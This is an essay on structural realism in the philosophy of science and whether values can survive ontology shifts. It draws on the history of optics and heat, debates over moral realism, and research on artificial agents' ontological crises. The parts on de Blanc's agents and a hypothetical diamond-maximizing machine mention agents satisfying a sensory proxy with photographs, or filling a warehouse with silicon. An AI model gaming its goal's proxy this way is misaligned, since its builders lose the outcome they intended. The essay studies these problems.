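# Structural realism as a model for carrying values through theory change

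## What happens to a value when its theory is replaced

Structural realism is the view in the philosophy of science that we should believe in the relations a successful theory describes but suspend judgement about the nature of the things they relate. Structural realists argue that the relations tend to reappear in the next theory, while the things often do not. John Worrall brought this view into current debate in 1989, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007). He was answering the pessimistic meta-induction, the argument that since many successful theories of the past were false, our present ones probably are too.

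Values also depend on theories of what exists. If there are no souls, someone who wants above all to save her soul is aiming at something that doesn't exist. On Worrall's account, knowledge survives the loss of its objects because the relations are kept, and the question is whether a value can survive in the same way. Philosophers of science, philosophers of moral language and researchers on artificial agents have each worked on part of an answer, mostly without reading one another, so several of the links between their arguments are inferences that none of them has defended.

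### A goal about diamonds

LessWrong's *ontology identification*, an article on a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, describes an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as it can. Its builders know about atoms but not nuclei. In the model of the world they give it, a carbon atom is a basic object without parts, and the goal is to maximize the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Later the machine gathers evidence for nuclear and quantum physics and adopts a better model, which contains protons, neutrons and quantum fields but no basic carbon atoms. The goal as the builders wrote it doesn't specify how much diamond an arrangement of fields contains.

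An ontology is the kinds of things, states and properties that exist according to a theory or model of the world. In an ontology shift, one ontology replaces another, and terms of the old one may then refer to nothing. Philosophers commonly find a theory's ontology by asking what must exist for its "there is a..." statements to be true. LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, rejects that test because two theories might be equivalent and still differ in the objects they mention. If he is right, some apparent ontology shifts are only changes of wording. The diamond machine's shift is more than a change of wording, because its old model cannot account for the evidence.

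A value is anything a person or agent cares about for its own sake. A utility function is one way to write values down exactly: it assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, writes an agent's goal as U: O₀ → ℝ, where the domain O₀ is the set of states in the agent's original ontology and ℝ is the real numbers. A state s of the new ontology O₁ does not belong to O₀, so U(s) is undefined.

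This differs from a goal's becoming hard to reach. If the machine learned instead that the nearby planets hold very little carbon, every outcome would still have a number, and the machine could still choose the best one available, though most of the numbers would be low. After the ontology shift the outcomes have no numbers, so the machine has no grounds for preferring one to another and cannot count its situation as a loss.

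What an agent then does depends on how its builders made it. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house, using a world model of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, and the program crashes because its utility function receives particles where it needs coins. The diamond machine would behave more strangely if its builders had limited it to hypotheses about classical atoms. The simplest such hypothesis that fits the quantum evidence is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the machine's camera. LessWrong contributors observe that the diamond machine would then behave exactly like one that considered quantum universes but gave them all the same utility. Either machine would be indifferent to the diamonds in our world.

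De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent uses. He finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world, and the inputs are only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. For example, an agent whose goal is for its camera to show diamonds could meet that goal with photographs of diamonds.

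People disagree about how badly humans suffer from the same difficulty. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives the stock example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that aims based on that faith have become obsolete or even nonsensical. Dai doubts that this case is severe, because an ontology of gods, oneself, other people and dumb matter changes little when the number of gods drops to zero. He worries more about replacing an ontology of people and pains with one of particles, because our values seem to take people and pains as their inputs. One participant in the discussion of *Which values are stable under ontology shifts?* sees no harm even there, because people went on valuing one another after learning that they were collections of atoms and had no immortal souls. Dai's less comforting explanation is that people have mostly kept the old ontology along with the old values and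 use physics only where it improves a prediction, so they have never had to decide which patterns of particles amount to pain. He does not expect this to keep working in a future where one mind may have a vast number of copies, or many minds may merge into one.

### Structure and isomorphism

A structure is a pattern of relations among things, described without saying what the things are. Bertrand Russell explains the idea in *My Philosophical Development* with the order of precedence among married couples. Suppose Adams outranks Brown, Brown outranks Clark, and their wives go in to formal dinners in the same order. When each wife is paired with her husband, one wife goes in ahead of another if and only if her husband outranks the other's husband. This pairing is an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching of two sets of things that preserves every relation in the structure. Of the six ways to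 pair the three women with the three men, only this one preserves the order.

Three stones ordered by the relation "heavier than" have the same structure as three officials ordered by rank. Someone who knows only the structure knows that there are three things and that some relation ranks them, but not whether they are stones or officials. Russell compares this to knowing the grammar of a sentence but not what its words mean. The sentence could have any number of meanings, all with the same logical form.

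Which structure a set of things has also depends on which relations we look at. Adams, Brown and Clark may be in one order by rank and another by age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* notes that one system can have several structures at once, which philosophers who locate structure in the things themselves have to account for.

### The structural proposal

The structural proposal applies the historical claim of structural realism to values. As an argument it runs as follows.

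1. When one successful theory replaces another, many of the relations that the old theory described survive in the new one, even where the old objects do not.
2. A value stated in the old theory's terms concerns certain objects as standing in certain relations.
3. For some values, what people cared about was the relations. The objects mattered only as the things that happened to stand in them.
4. If the relations that such a value concerns are among the survivors, then some things in the new ontology stand in them.
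5. Those things inherit the value. So, to keep a value through an ontology shift, keep the relations in which it consists.

Structural realism supplies only the claim that relations survive a change of theory. Worrall's argument is about belief, and by itself it implies nothing about what anyone should want. Among writers on agents, de Blanc comes closest to the proposal. He requires that a translation between two ontologies depend on the structure of the models, not the labels on their states, and that it be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. He then uses a computer to search for the translation closest to an isomorphism.

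The claim that people care about relations and not objects is false of some values. A collector who wants Vermeer's own canvas will not accept a perfect copy, even though the copy has all the same relations of colour and shape. A defender of the claim can answer that "painted by Vermeer" is also a relation, but it is a relation to one particular man, so the value still depends on an object.

Many relations can survive a change of theory without including the ones a particular value needs. The relations that structural realists point to are mostly equations, which survive because they predict well, not because they capture what people care about. Diamond is a favorable case for the proposal, since chemists still speak of carbon bonds after the discovery of the nucleus. Even so, one of the definitions that LessWrong's article suggests trying, "things that are bound to four similar things",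 also fits crystalline silicon, so a machine that relied on it could fill its warehouse with silicon instead of diamond.

### A guide to truth and a rule of fidelity

The proposal has two quite different uses, and people who don't distinguish them will take evidence for one as evidence for the other.

If structural realism is used as a guide to truth, a relation's survival through changes of theory is evidence that it is real. Over the centuries, the focus of moral outlooks has shifted from divine commands to natural rights to human welfare. If some relation has survived these shifts, perhaps the one between harming a person and owing that person something, then on this reading it is probably real. The argument follows the structural realist's argument about physics, and it assumes that there are moral facts for the surviving relations to match.

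That presupposition is moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes two claims that moral realists share: moral statements purport to report facts, and at least some of them are true. Stronger versions add that the facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Non-cognitivists reject the first claim and think moral statements express emotions or take a stand. Error theorists accept the first claim but deny that any moral statement is true. For them, moral talk resembles talk of phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. An error theorist could agree that a moral relation has survived every revision so far and conclude nothing from it.

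Moral realists also have reason for caution. The survival of equations in physics is impressive because those equations had made successful predictions. Gilbert Harman and J. L. Mackie argued that, given our upbringing and culture, we would hold the moral beliefs we do whether or not there were moral facts. If so, the survival of a moral relation may show only that parents kept teaching it. Some realists reply that moral facts do explain events, as Hitler's depravity explains what he did. The matter is open, but survival is a guide to moral truth only if this reply works, and the argument from survival in physics needs no comparable defense.

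As a rule of fidelity, the proposal is only that a value translated in this way is still the same value. This can be true even if there are no moral facts. A person can ask whether she still wants what she used to want, just as a translator can ask whether a version of a poem is faithful without thinking that the poem is true.

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a related rule without appealing to any irreducible property of rightness. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Such a person might stop caring about warmth, or might come to care about the motion exactly as she cared about warmth. Both outcomes are consistent, and nobody who reached one would want to switch to the other, so wanting to be consistent gives her no reason to prefer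 either. Yudkowsky recommends keeping the value. He acknowledges that this is a normative principle, which appeals to what seems sensible to someone who is still undecided.

However, a person can be faithful to more than one thing. Suppose she had accepted the old theory that heat is a fluid, caloric, and decided that this fluid made warmth good. Once the theory is replaced, she could look for the nearest thing to caloric in modern physics (electricity, maybe) or go back to the feeling for warmth she had before the theory. Yudkowsky's Arbital article favours going back, at least where the theory rested on a mistake of fact. Fidelity also doesn't make a value good, since a cruel value can be preserved as faithfully as a kind one.

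### What would make a translation correct

The two uses differ most where two translations compete. Once the diamond machine knows about neutrons, it must decide whether carbon-14 counts, since carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. LessWrong's article likens this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, once we think of a person as a set of brain regions and abilities, some of which chimpanzees have. Suppose two translations of "person" into those terms agree on every human being but disagree about chimpanzees. For a moral realist, there is a fact about whether we should care for chimpanzees as we care for persons, and at most one of the translations fits it. "The correct translation" then means the true one. Without such a fact, both translations may be equally faithful to what people valued before the question came up, and we would have to decide between them.

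Moral realism does not specify which moral claims are true, so a realist can be sure that one translation of a value is right and have no idea which. And if moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as weaker versions of realism allow, a question that those attitudes leave open may have no answer, even for a realist.

Participants in an Alignment Forum discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification* argued over the same point without using the terms of moral philosophy. One held that without a true boundary between diamond and everything else, there is no fact of the matter, and nobody could guarantee that a translation is safe. Another replied that the true boundary need not cover every case, and can leave open what to say about a diamond that someone takes apart molecule by molecule and reassembles.

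Some translations may have a correct answer for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, study two agents who agree on the probabilities of certain observations and on how to divide them into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with her own hidden variable, and once that variable is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. They prove that the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be computable from the second's, whichever variable the second uses, exactly when each part of the observations is enough on its own to determine the first agent's variable. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which can be determined from any sizeable portion of the gas. Where the condition holds, the old concept can be computed from the new model. The theorem doesn't settle whether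 to go on wanting what the concept describes, so that question still requires the rule of fidelity.

### Five steps

Anyone who means to carry a value through an ontology shift by its relations has five things to do.

1. Decide whether relations are the right thing to keep. This turns on whether they really survive when scientists change theories, and on whether anything similar happens when moral theories change.
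2. Write the value as a set of relations, without the names of the old objects.
3. Match the old theory to the new one, so that each of those relations has a counterpart.
4. Check whether the match is the only one. Three officials in order of rank match three stones in order of weight in a single way. If the relation runs in a circle, as when rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, then any other circle of three matches it in three ways, and nothing in the structure favours one of them.
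5. Try the method on cases where people already have firm opinions about what a faithful translation would preserve.

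## Which parts of scientific theories survive

Step 1 depends partly on history. If the relations in successful theories usually vanished along with the objects, nobody would have reason to expect a value to survive an ontology shift through its relations. Philosophers of science have argued about this history mainly to decide how much of present science to believe.

### Success in theories we now reject

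Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, even about things nobody can observe. Their main argument, the no-miracles argument, takes its name from Hilary Putnam's remark in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". In 1818, for example, Augustin-Jean Fresnel presented a theory in a prize-winning paper that light consists of waves. Siméon Poisson worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc ought to have a bright spot at its center. Experimenters then found the spot. It would be a strange coincidence if a theory that was entirely wrong about light led to such an unexpected result, and realists think science has had too many such results for coincidence to explain.

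Critics including Colin Howson, P.D. Magnus and Craig Callender object that the argument from a theory's success to its truth ignores what proportion of proposed theories are true. Suppose that one in a thousand is approximately true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5 per cent of the false ones also succeed. A thousand theories then yield one true success and about fifty false ones, so a successful theory has only a 2 per cent chance of being true. If half the theories were true, the chance would be 95 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Magnus and Callender conclude that we should argue about particular theories rather than about science as a whole.

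In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Larry Laudan (1981) used the history of science to argue against realism. He listed twelve theories that were successful in their day but whose central terms, as far as we can now tell, refer to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres once thought to carry the planets, the medical theory that explained illness by the balance of four bodily fluids, the phlogiston theory of burning, the caloric theory of heat, and the optical ether, the medium thought to carry light waves. Laudan chose these examples himself, and he guessed, without counting, that for every successful past theory whose terms do refer, one could find half a dozen whose terms mostly don't.

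The inference that philosophers draw from such cases is the pessimistic meta-induction.

1. Many past theories were empirically successful, and yet scientists later rejected them, and by the standards of our present theories their central terms refer to nothing.
2. Our present theories are no different in kind from those.
3. So, probably, scientists will replace our present theories too, and some of the central terms in them will turn out to refer to nothing.
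4. So we should not believe that our present theories are approximately true or that their central terms refer.

Realists usually dispute the second premise by counting only mature sciences, or only theories that predicted something new and surprising. The ether theory passes both tests, since it belongs to nineteenth-century physics and its prediction of the bright spot was very surprising. Other critics doubt that the conclusion follows from the premises, because the relevant proportions are missing, much as they are in the no-miracles argument. A similar induction from discarded moral outlooks would threaten present moral beliefs.

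Laudan's cases also support a non-inductive argument. A theory cannot be approximately true, he says, if its central terms refer to nothing. Yet some such theories made surprising predictions that came true. So approximate truth cannot explain every such success, and realists need some further reason to think it explains the success of our current theories. A few good examples are enough for this argument, whatever proportion of past theories they represent.

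Some realists reply that "ether" referred to whatever causes the phenomena that led physicists to introduce the word, which we now call the electromagnetic field. If this reply worked generally, the structural proposal would be largely unnecessary, because the objects people valued would survive under new descriptions. Laudan answered that it makes reference too easy, since any term introduced to explain something would then refer to the cause of that thing. Aristotle would have been unknowingly talking about paths through Einstein's curved spacetime when he discussed the natural motion of a falling stone.

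### Worrall's answer

Worrall thinks that realists and their critics are both partly right. He argues that when physicists moved from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's theory of the electromagnetic field, they kept Fresnel's equations as well as his correct predictions, but not his account of what light is. On his view, the success of Fresnel's theory was no miracle, because the equations described real relations. The ether belonged to Fresnel's account of what stood in those relations, so its abandonment is a warning only against claims of that kind.

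Laudan had already considered something like this position and thought no realist could want it. He argued that an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory assigns a value to every variable in the old one, and the two sets of values agree closely under suitable conditions. Ether theorists described the ether's density and compressibility. A theory without an ether can't assign values to these, so the old theory as a whole can't be a limiting case of the new one. Laudan allowed that someone might be content to recover only the mathematics, but he called such people "closet positivists" and held that a genuine realist must want the ontology back as well. Worrall takes the option that Laudan dismissed. They disagree less about the history than about whether belief in the relations alone is worth calling realism.

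Structure can also survive in theories without equations. Chemists who believed in phlogiston held that burning, breathing and the change of a metal to powder under heat are processes of one kind, and that smelting ore reverses them. Lavoisier replaced phlogiston with oxygen and kept this whole classification, though he thought a burning substance absorbs something and his predecessors thought it releases something. Examples like this matter for the structural proposal because few people's values take the form of equations.

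### Light at a glass surface

Worrall's example is precise enough to check. When a ray of light in air meets a flat piece of glass, part of it reflects and part enters the glass and bends. Snell's law is sin i = n sin r, where i is the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, r is the same angle for the ray inside the glass, and n is the refractive index of the glass, about 1.5.

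Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid filling all space, and that the vibration was at right angles to the ray. Any such vibration is a combination of two polarizations, one in the plane that contains the incoming and reflected rays and the other perpendicular to that plane. Fresnel calculated the amplitude, or size, of the reflected and transmitted vibrations as fractions of the incoming one. The table gives his formulas as Noah Stemeroff presents them in *Structural Realism and the Interpretation of Mathematical Structure* (2022), with the results for a ray that arrives at 45 degrees.

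| Fraction of the incoming amplitude | Formula | Air to glass at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected, in the plane | tan(i − r) / tan(i + r) | 0.092 |
| Reflected, perpendicular to the plane | sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) | 0.303 |
| Transmitted, in the plane | 2 sin r cos i / (sin(i + r) cos(i − r)) | 0.728 |
| Transmitted, perpendicular to the plane | 2 sin r cos i / sin(i + r) | 0.697 |

Snell's law gives sin r = 0.707 / 1.5 = 0.471, so r is about 28.1 degrees, i − r is 16.9 degrees and i + r is 73.1 degrees. The sines of i − r and i + r are 0.290 and 0.957, and their ratio is 0.303. The tangents are 0.303 and 3.297, and their ratio is 0.092. The intensity of light is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the glass reflects about 0.85 per cent of the light in the first polarization, from the tangent ratio, and 9.2 per cent in the second, from the sine ratio.

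In Maxwell's theory, light is an oscillation of electric and magnetic fields. Maxwell himself still believed in an ether, but physicists who gave it up after Einstein's work of 1905 kept Maxwell's equations, and in their version of the theory nothing material vibrates. Yet the same formulas follow, and by nearly the same route. Take the perpendicular polarization, let the incoming amplitude be 1, and call the reflected and transmitted amplitudes R and T. Fresnel assumed that the vibration is continuous across the surface:

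1 + R = T

He also assumed that no energy disappears there. The energy that a wave delivers grows with the square of its amplitude and with the width of the beam, which is proportional to cos i outside the glass and cos r inside. Fresnel took the ether to be denser in glass by a factor of n², and light moves more slowly there by a factor of n, so the light inside gains one further factor of n:

(1 − R²) cos i = n T² cos r

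Since 1 − R² is (1 − R)(1 + R), dividing the second equation by the first gives:

(1 − R) cos i = n T cos r

Maxwell's theory also has two conditions at the surface. The electric field along the surface is equally strong on both sides, which gives 1 + R = T, where R and T are now strengths of the electric field. The magnetic field along the surface is equally strong on both sides, which gives (1 − R) cos i = n T cos r. Fresnel had the same two equations. Solving them gives R = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r), or −0.303 in the example. The minus sign means that the reflected wave is upside down, which does not affect the intensity.

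So the two calculations are isomorphic. If we match the movement of the ether with the electric field, and the density of the ether with the permittivity of the glass (a measure of its response to an electric field, which for ordinary glass equals n²), every relation in one calculation holds in the other, though an elastic solid and an electric field have almost nothing else in common.

### Epistemic and ontic versions

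Structural realists disagree about what lies behind the relations. On the epistemic version, there are objects with a nature of their own, but science can tell us only how they are related. Worrall found the idea in the work of Henri Poincaré, who wrote of "real objects which Nature will hide forever from our eyes". On the ontic version, which James Ladyman and Steven French developed, structure is what fundamentally exists. Some of its defenders deny that there are objects, some allow objects but deny that they are individuals, and some deny only that objects have intrinsic natures. Ladyman says he never meant to deny the existence of objects altogether.

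Ladyman objects that epistemic structural realism doesn't solve the problem of theory change. Its proponents still think some hidden things stand in Fresnel's relations, and physicists' accounts of those things changed radically. Ladyman would explain the success of science by what he calls modal structure, meaning the relations between conditions and what would happen under them. For example, Newton explained why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth by how the Earth's gravity acts on it. Physicists have replaced Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's but kept this explanation, including what it implies about how the Moon would have rotated under different conditions.

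The structural proposal doesn't need the ontic version. Someone who wants to keep a friendship alive doesn't need to know whether particles or relations are fundamental in physics. The ontic version would also make one premise of the proposal trivial. If everything is structure, then friends, diamonds and paintings are all structure, so anyone who cares about them cares about relations. That wouldn't help identify which relations a particular value depends on.

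The proposal needs all of epistemic structural realism if it is used as a guide to truth, but only the historical part if it is used as a rule of fidelity. The historical part is the claim that the old relations still hold among some things in the new theory, which even someone who regards equations as mere tools for prediction can accept. Either way, the proposal faces an objection that M. H. A. Newman raised in 1928, that a bare pattern of relations can be found in almost any collection with enough members.

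### How much structure survives

Defenders of structural realism acknowledge that few theory changes are as tidy as the one from Fresnel to Maxwell. In *Structural Realism: Continuity and Its Limits*, Ioannis Votsis (2011) begins with a strong version of their argument, which claims that only structural parts of successful theories survive, that survival implies approximate truth, and that disappearance implies approximate falsity. He tests these claims against the historical record and weakens them several times, concluding that approximately all of the structure responsible for a theory's success survives in some form, and that survival is a reliable guide to approximate truth but no guarantee.

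Most equations survive only as limiting cases. Newton's formula for momentum is mv, mass times velocity, while Einstein's is mv / √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, 30 kilometers a second, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. At six-tenths of the speed of light, Einstein's figure is 25 per cent higher. Newton's formula is strictly false for anything that moves, but it is an excellent approximation for almost everything people deal with.

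For a value, this kind of survival is sometimes enough. Two sisters, in Paris and Sydney, might want to light a candle at the same moment every year. In Newton's physics, "at the same moment" relates two events, but Einstein's adds a state of motion, so people who move differently can disagree about which events are simultaneous. The sisters and a passenger on any airliner would disagree by less than a ten-millionth of a second, which is too small to matter. But if one sister moved to a planet four light years away, a traveler going from one sister to the other at half the speed of light would measure the candles as lit more than two years apart. The sisters' original wish doesn't specify whose measurement counts.

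Votsis, building on work by Michael Redhead, counts such a change as preserving structure if at least some defining features remain, because two structures picked at random would very rarely share any. For example, a circle bent into an irregular closed curve loses its center, the point equally distant from every point on the line, but it still encloses an area and has no ends. If the circle is turned into a straight line, it loses all of these features. This is a reasonable standard for judging whether an old theory was partly right, but a poor one for judging whether a value has survived, because the lost feature may be the one that somebody cared about.

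Votsis also excludes structure that did not contribute to a theory's successes. Kyle Stanford, a critic of realism, had offered a counterexample in August Weismann's claim that different cells in an embryo receive different parts of the hereditary material, a claim about structure that biologists abandoned. Votsis answers that it never led to successful predictions, so structural realists had no reason to expect it to last. He treats the planetary vortices of Descartes's followers in the same way. They explained why the planets all circle the Sun in the same direction and nearly the same plane, which Newton's followers could not explain. But nobody ever detected a vortex, and comet Halley and Neptune's moon Triton orbit in the opposite direction from the one the theory requires.

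Poiseuille's law is a proposed loss that is harder to dismiss. It gives the rate at which a fluid flows smoothly along a tube as Q = πr⁴P / 8ηL, where r is the tube's radius, L its length, P the pressure difference between its ends and η the fluid's viscosity. Physicians apply it to blood. The philosopher Hans Radder argues that nobody can derive the law from the quantum theory of fluids. Votsis replies that it has survived because scientists never gave it up, even though it has no place in the newer theory. He accepts that this conflicts with the view that each theory absorbs the one before it.

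These replies defend structural realism as a thesis about science, but they do less to defend the structural proposal about values. Someone in the Middle Ages might have valued humanity's position at the center of the universe. Astronomers after Copernicus kept the relative positions of the planets and the Sun, which they needed for prediction, and dropped the idea of a privileged center. A structural realist can dismiss centrality as a relation that never contributed to predictions, but the person who valued it has still lost what she cared about.

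True ideas can also disappear and false ones survive, as Votsis points out. The idea that heat is the motion of particles goes back to antiquity, disappeared, returned in the sixteenth century and was widely accepted only in the nineteenth. The false idea that things keep moving only while something pushes them lasted for centuries, which Votsis attributes more to human habits of thought than to evidence.

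### Equations and their frameworks

Even if an equation survives intact, Stemeroff doubts that it must still describe the same thing in the world. An equation describes something only within a framework that includes accounts of space and time and of how the experiment works. Fresnel's formulas concern light at the surface of the glass, but we observe light only after it has interacted with matter in a screen or the eye. Linking the formulas to observation therefore requires a theory of that interaction.

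Augustin-Louis Cauchy, following a suggestion of Fresnel's, explained why glass bends different colors by different amounts. In his theory, the spacing of the atoms affects the ether, and blue light should always bend more than red. In 1862 Leroux found that a prism filled with iodine gas bends red light more than blue. Maxwell's later theory relied on natural frequencies at which the atoms vibrate, and its wave equation was different from Cauchy's. So physicists dropped a piece of mathematical structure that had worked for ordinary glass.

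Stemeroff admits that a structural realist may be able to cope with this. Cauchy and Maxwell both treated light as a wave that vibrates across its path, both accounted for the colors by adding terms to the wave's equation, and within a certain range of frequencies Cauchy's formula approaches Maxwell's. Quantum theory is a harder case for the structural realist because it changed the account of light, matter and observation all at once. In the glass example, the 9.2 per cent that Fresnel would have called a share of the wave's energy is now the probability that the glass reflects a single photon, a particle of light, though the number and its dependence on the angle are the same. Stemeroff warns that philosophers who rewrite old physics in modern terms and then find that the two match may be creating the continuity themselves.

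Ladyman and Don Ross try to avoid this problem by looking for continuity in patterns of data, which scientists pick out with measuring instruments. But instruments depend on theories too. Physicists at CERN's particle accelerator must discard most of their data before anyone examines it, and they choose what to keep partly by the theory they are testing. I infer that the structural proposal faces a practical version of the same problem. A machine whose goal is to bring about a certain relation must be able to detect that relation, and its old way of doing so may rely on the part of the theory that has been abandoned.

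### Choosing before the new theory arrives

Stanford's more general objection is to how realists decide which parts of an old theory deserve credit. *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (Stanford 2003) argues that they use the present theory to decide both which parts of the old theory were true and which parts produced its successes. It is therefore no surprise that the two sets of parts turn out to be the same. This match doesn't show that anyone could have picked those parts out at the time, which is what we would need to do with our own theories.

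Even the scientists best placed to judge which parts of a theory would survive often got it wrong. Maxwell, as Laudan reports, thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Sadi Carnot's 1824 theory of heat engines contained two relations, and nothing in their form showed at the time which would last. The first was that the most work an engine can extract from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. The second was that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in, since caloric cannot disappear. Physicists kept the first and rejected the second. An ideal engine running between 500 K and 300 K turns 40 per cent of its heat into work, so for every 100 joules of heat it takes in, it gives out 60, not the 100 that Carnot's second relation requires.

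Worrall's advice to trust the equations is therefore too coarse, but realists have better replies. Votsis makes empirical merit the test, and scientists can assess that without waiting for a new theory. By this test, the relation that failed was reasonable to accept. When someone mixes hot and cold water, the hot water gives up as much heat as the cold water gains, and the relation still holds in cases like this, where no work is done. So a cautious person in 1824 could have kept the relation with a note of the conditions under which people had tested it. Cauchy's formula for glass would have lasted with a similar note.

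Another reply is to trace which assumptions a successful calculation used. Saatsi (2005) recommends believing in the properties that are responsible for a theory's success and that quite different kinds of things could have. Fresnel's calculation for the perpendicular polarization never uses the solidity of the ether, and a careful reader in the 1820s could have noticed this without knowing any electromagnetism. But the calculation does use the ether's density, and that reader could not have known that a different quantity, also proportional to n², would replace it. Stathis Psillos, who defends standard realism, even argues that the ether was essential to Fresnel's thinking, though he adds that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field.

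I think these replies show that hindsight isn't the only guide to which parts of a theory will last. They are much less help to someone trying to carry a value through theory change. She needs relations that will survive and that she cares about, and a record of successful prediction is evidence only that they will survive.

She also can't solve this by listing the theories that might come next and keeping whatever they share. Stanford has argued from the history of science that scientists repeatedly failed to think of the theories that would later replace their own, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives. The builders of the diamond machine knew nothing of nuclei, so they could not have considered carbon-14. A wrong guess may also be harder to correct. A physicist who trusted the wrong part of a theory can revise her belief when new evidence appears, but a machine with the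 wrong relation written into its goal may have no reason to regard that goal as a mistake.

The obvious remedy is for an agent to store the old theory and the old value in full, and to choose which relations to keep only when it has the new theory to compare them with. De Blanc's procedure works this way, since it starts from two ontologies that are already known. Waiting is better than guessing, but it isn't possible for someone who drafts a will or builds a machine that nobody will be able to correct later.

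Waiting until the new theory arrives also brings back Stanford's circularity, because a person may then decide that she had always cared about whatever is left. A believer who has lost her faith, for example, may say that the community was always what mattered to her. She may be right, but if she worked this out by looking at what remained, the fit between her old value and the new world is no evidence that she has kept the value. For evidence, she would need some record from before the change of what she would have said if offered the community without God.

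## Whether moral theories keep their structure as they change

Worrall could point to Fresnel's equations, which physicists kept after they gave up the ether. The structural proposal would be easier to accept if ethics had a similar record, in which people discarded successive accounts of right and wrong but kept some of the relations in them. The philosophers whose work is most relevant were arguing about moral realism, not defending structural realism about morality, so the comparison with Fresnel is an inference from reading their arguments alongside Worrall's.

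### An induction from past moral beliefs

Aristotle described the art of justly acquiring slaves as a kind of hunting or war. The Book of Exodus prescribes a punishment for a man who beats his slave to death, but none if the slave gets up after a day or two. In the Middle Ages people could be put to death for stealing cabbages. Michael Huemer (2016) collects these cases in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* and considers how a skeptic about moral knowledge could argue from them. The skeptic's argument can be put in the same form as the pessimistic meta-induction about science.

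1. Many past societies were seriously mistaken in some of their central moral beliefs.
2. Most people in those societies took their moral beliefs from the surrounding culture, and we do the same.
3. So, probably, some of our own central moral beliefs are seriously mistaken.
4. So we should not claim to know that our present moral beliefs are true.

The moral skeptic can defend the first premise without assuming that present morality is correct. The premise seems to depend on that assumption, much as Laudan's claim that there is no ether depended on present physics. But past societies contradicted one another about slavery, killing and the authority of the gods, so if there are moral facts, many of these societies must have been wrong about something, whichever was right.

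In another respect, the moral induction is weaker. Laudan's examples troubled realists because the rejected theories had been successful, but Aristotle's view of slavery never passed a test like the one Fresnel's theory passed when the bright spot appeared. A moral realist can therefore compare Aristotle's view to astrology, which was never well supported, and deny that its failure threatens beliefs with better support. She must then explain what better support our present moral beliefs have. She also can't answer the skeptic as Worrall answered Laudan. Worrall credited the equations with Fresnel's successful predictions, but if a moral outlook has had no such successes, we can't use them to identify which part of it deserves credit.

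Huemer replies to the skeptic that he believes the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because the experts in his society say so, though he couldn't explain how they calculated it. In ancient Egypt, trusting the experts might have led him to believe that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture. We still think he knows the Earth's age, because his experts used a reliable method. In the same way, he says, a person brought up to condemn slavery can know that it is wrong if her culture reached that view by a reliable process.

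He has a gradual process in mind. Some people in every generation are a little less biased than their neighbors and see a few of their society's moral errors. They tend to be reflective and influential, so their views spread, and the next generation of reformers starts from those views. The main evidence that this process exists and leads toward the truth is the history of the last few centuries.

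### The liberal trend

Europe's annual murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3 in recent times. Every country has now outlawed slavery, most of them within the past two hundred years. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, but by 2011 about half were. Huemer argues that these changes, along with the decline of torture, conquest and legal racism, lead toward liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects each person's dignity and opposes gratuitous violence and coercion.

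He thinks that only a moral realist can explain the trend toward liberal values without a large coincidence. If liberal values helped people to have more surviving children, they should have become common long before recorded history. If they didn't help, natural selection explains only the older values. Selection also can't explain the end of legal segregation in the United States in the 1960s, which happened far too quickly for genes to change. Culture can change that fast, and industrial economies may have had less use for slaves. But women's suffrage, the decline of torture and the spread of democracy would each need a separate explanation, and it would be a coincidence that all these changes fit one coherent outlook.

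Huemer explains the abolition of slavery by claiming that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, that slavery is seriously unjust, and that people tend to abolish what they regard as seriously unjust. It follows that people were likely to abolish slavery sooner or later. On this account, the injustice of slavery made abolition predictable without physically causing anything.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that such a trend exists, but thinks that a Western point of view and selective examples make it look stronger than it is. He rejects the argument from coincidence because the changes were not independent of one another. American campaigners for racial equality and for women's equality influenced each other through their appeals to rights. India's independence movement inspired others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration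 of Human Rights at the United Nations in 1948, soon after a war that had affected most of them. Societies that grow richer and trade with one another also face similar problems of cooperation, which often have similar solutions.

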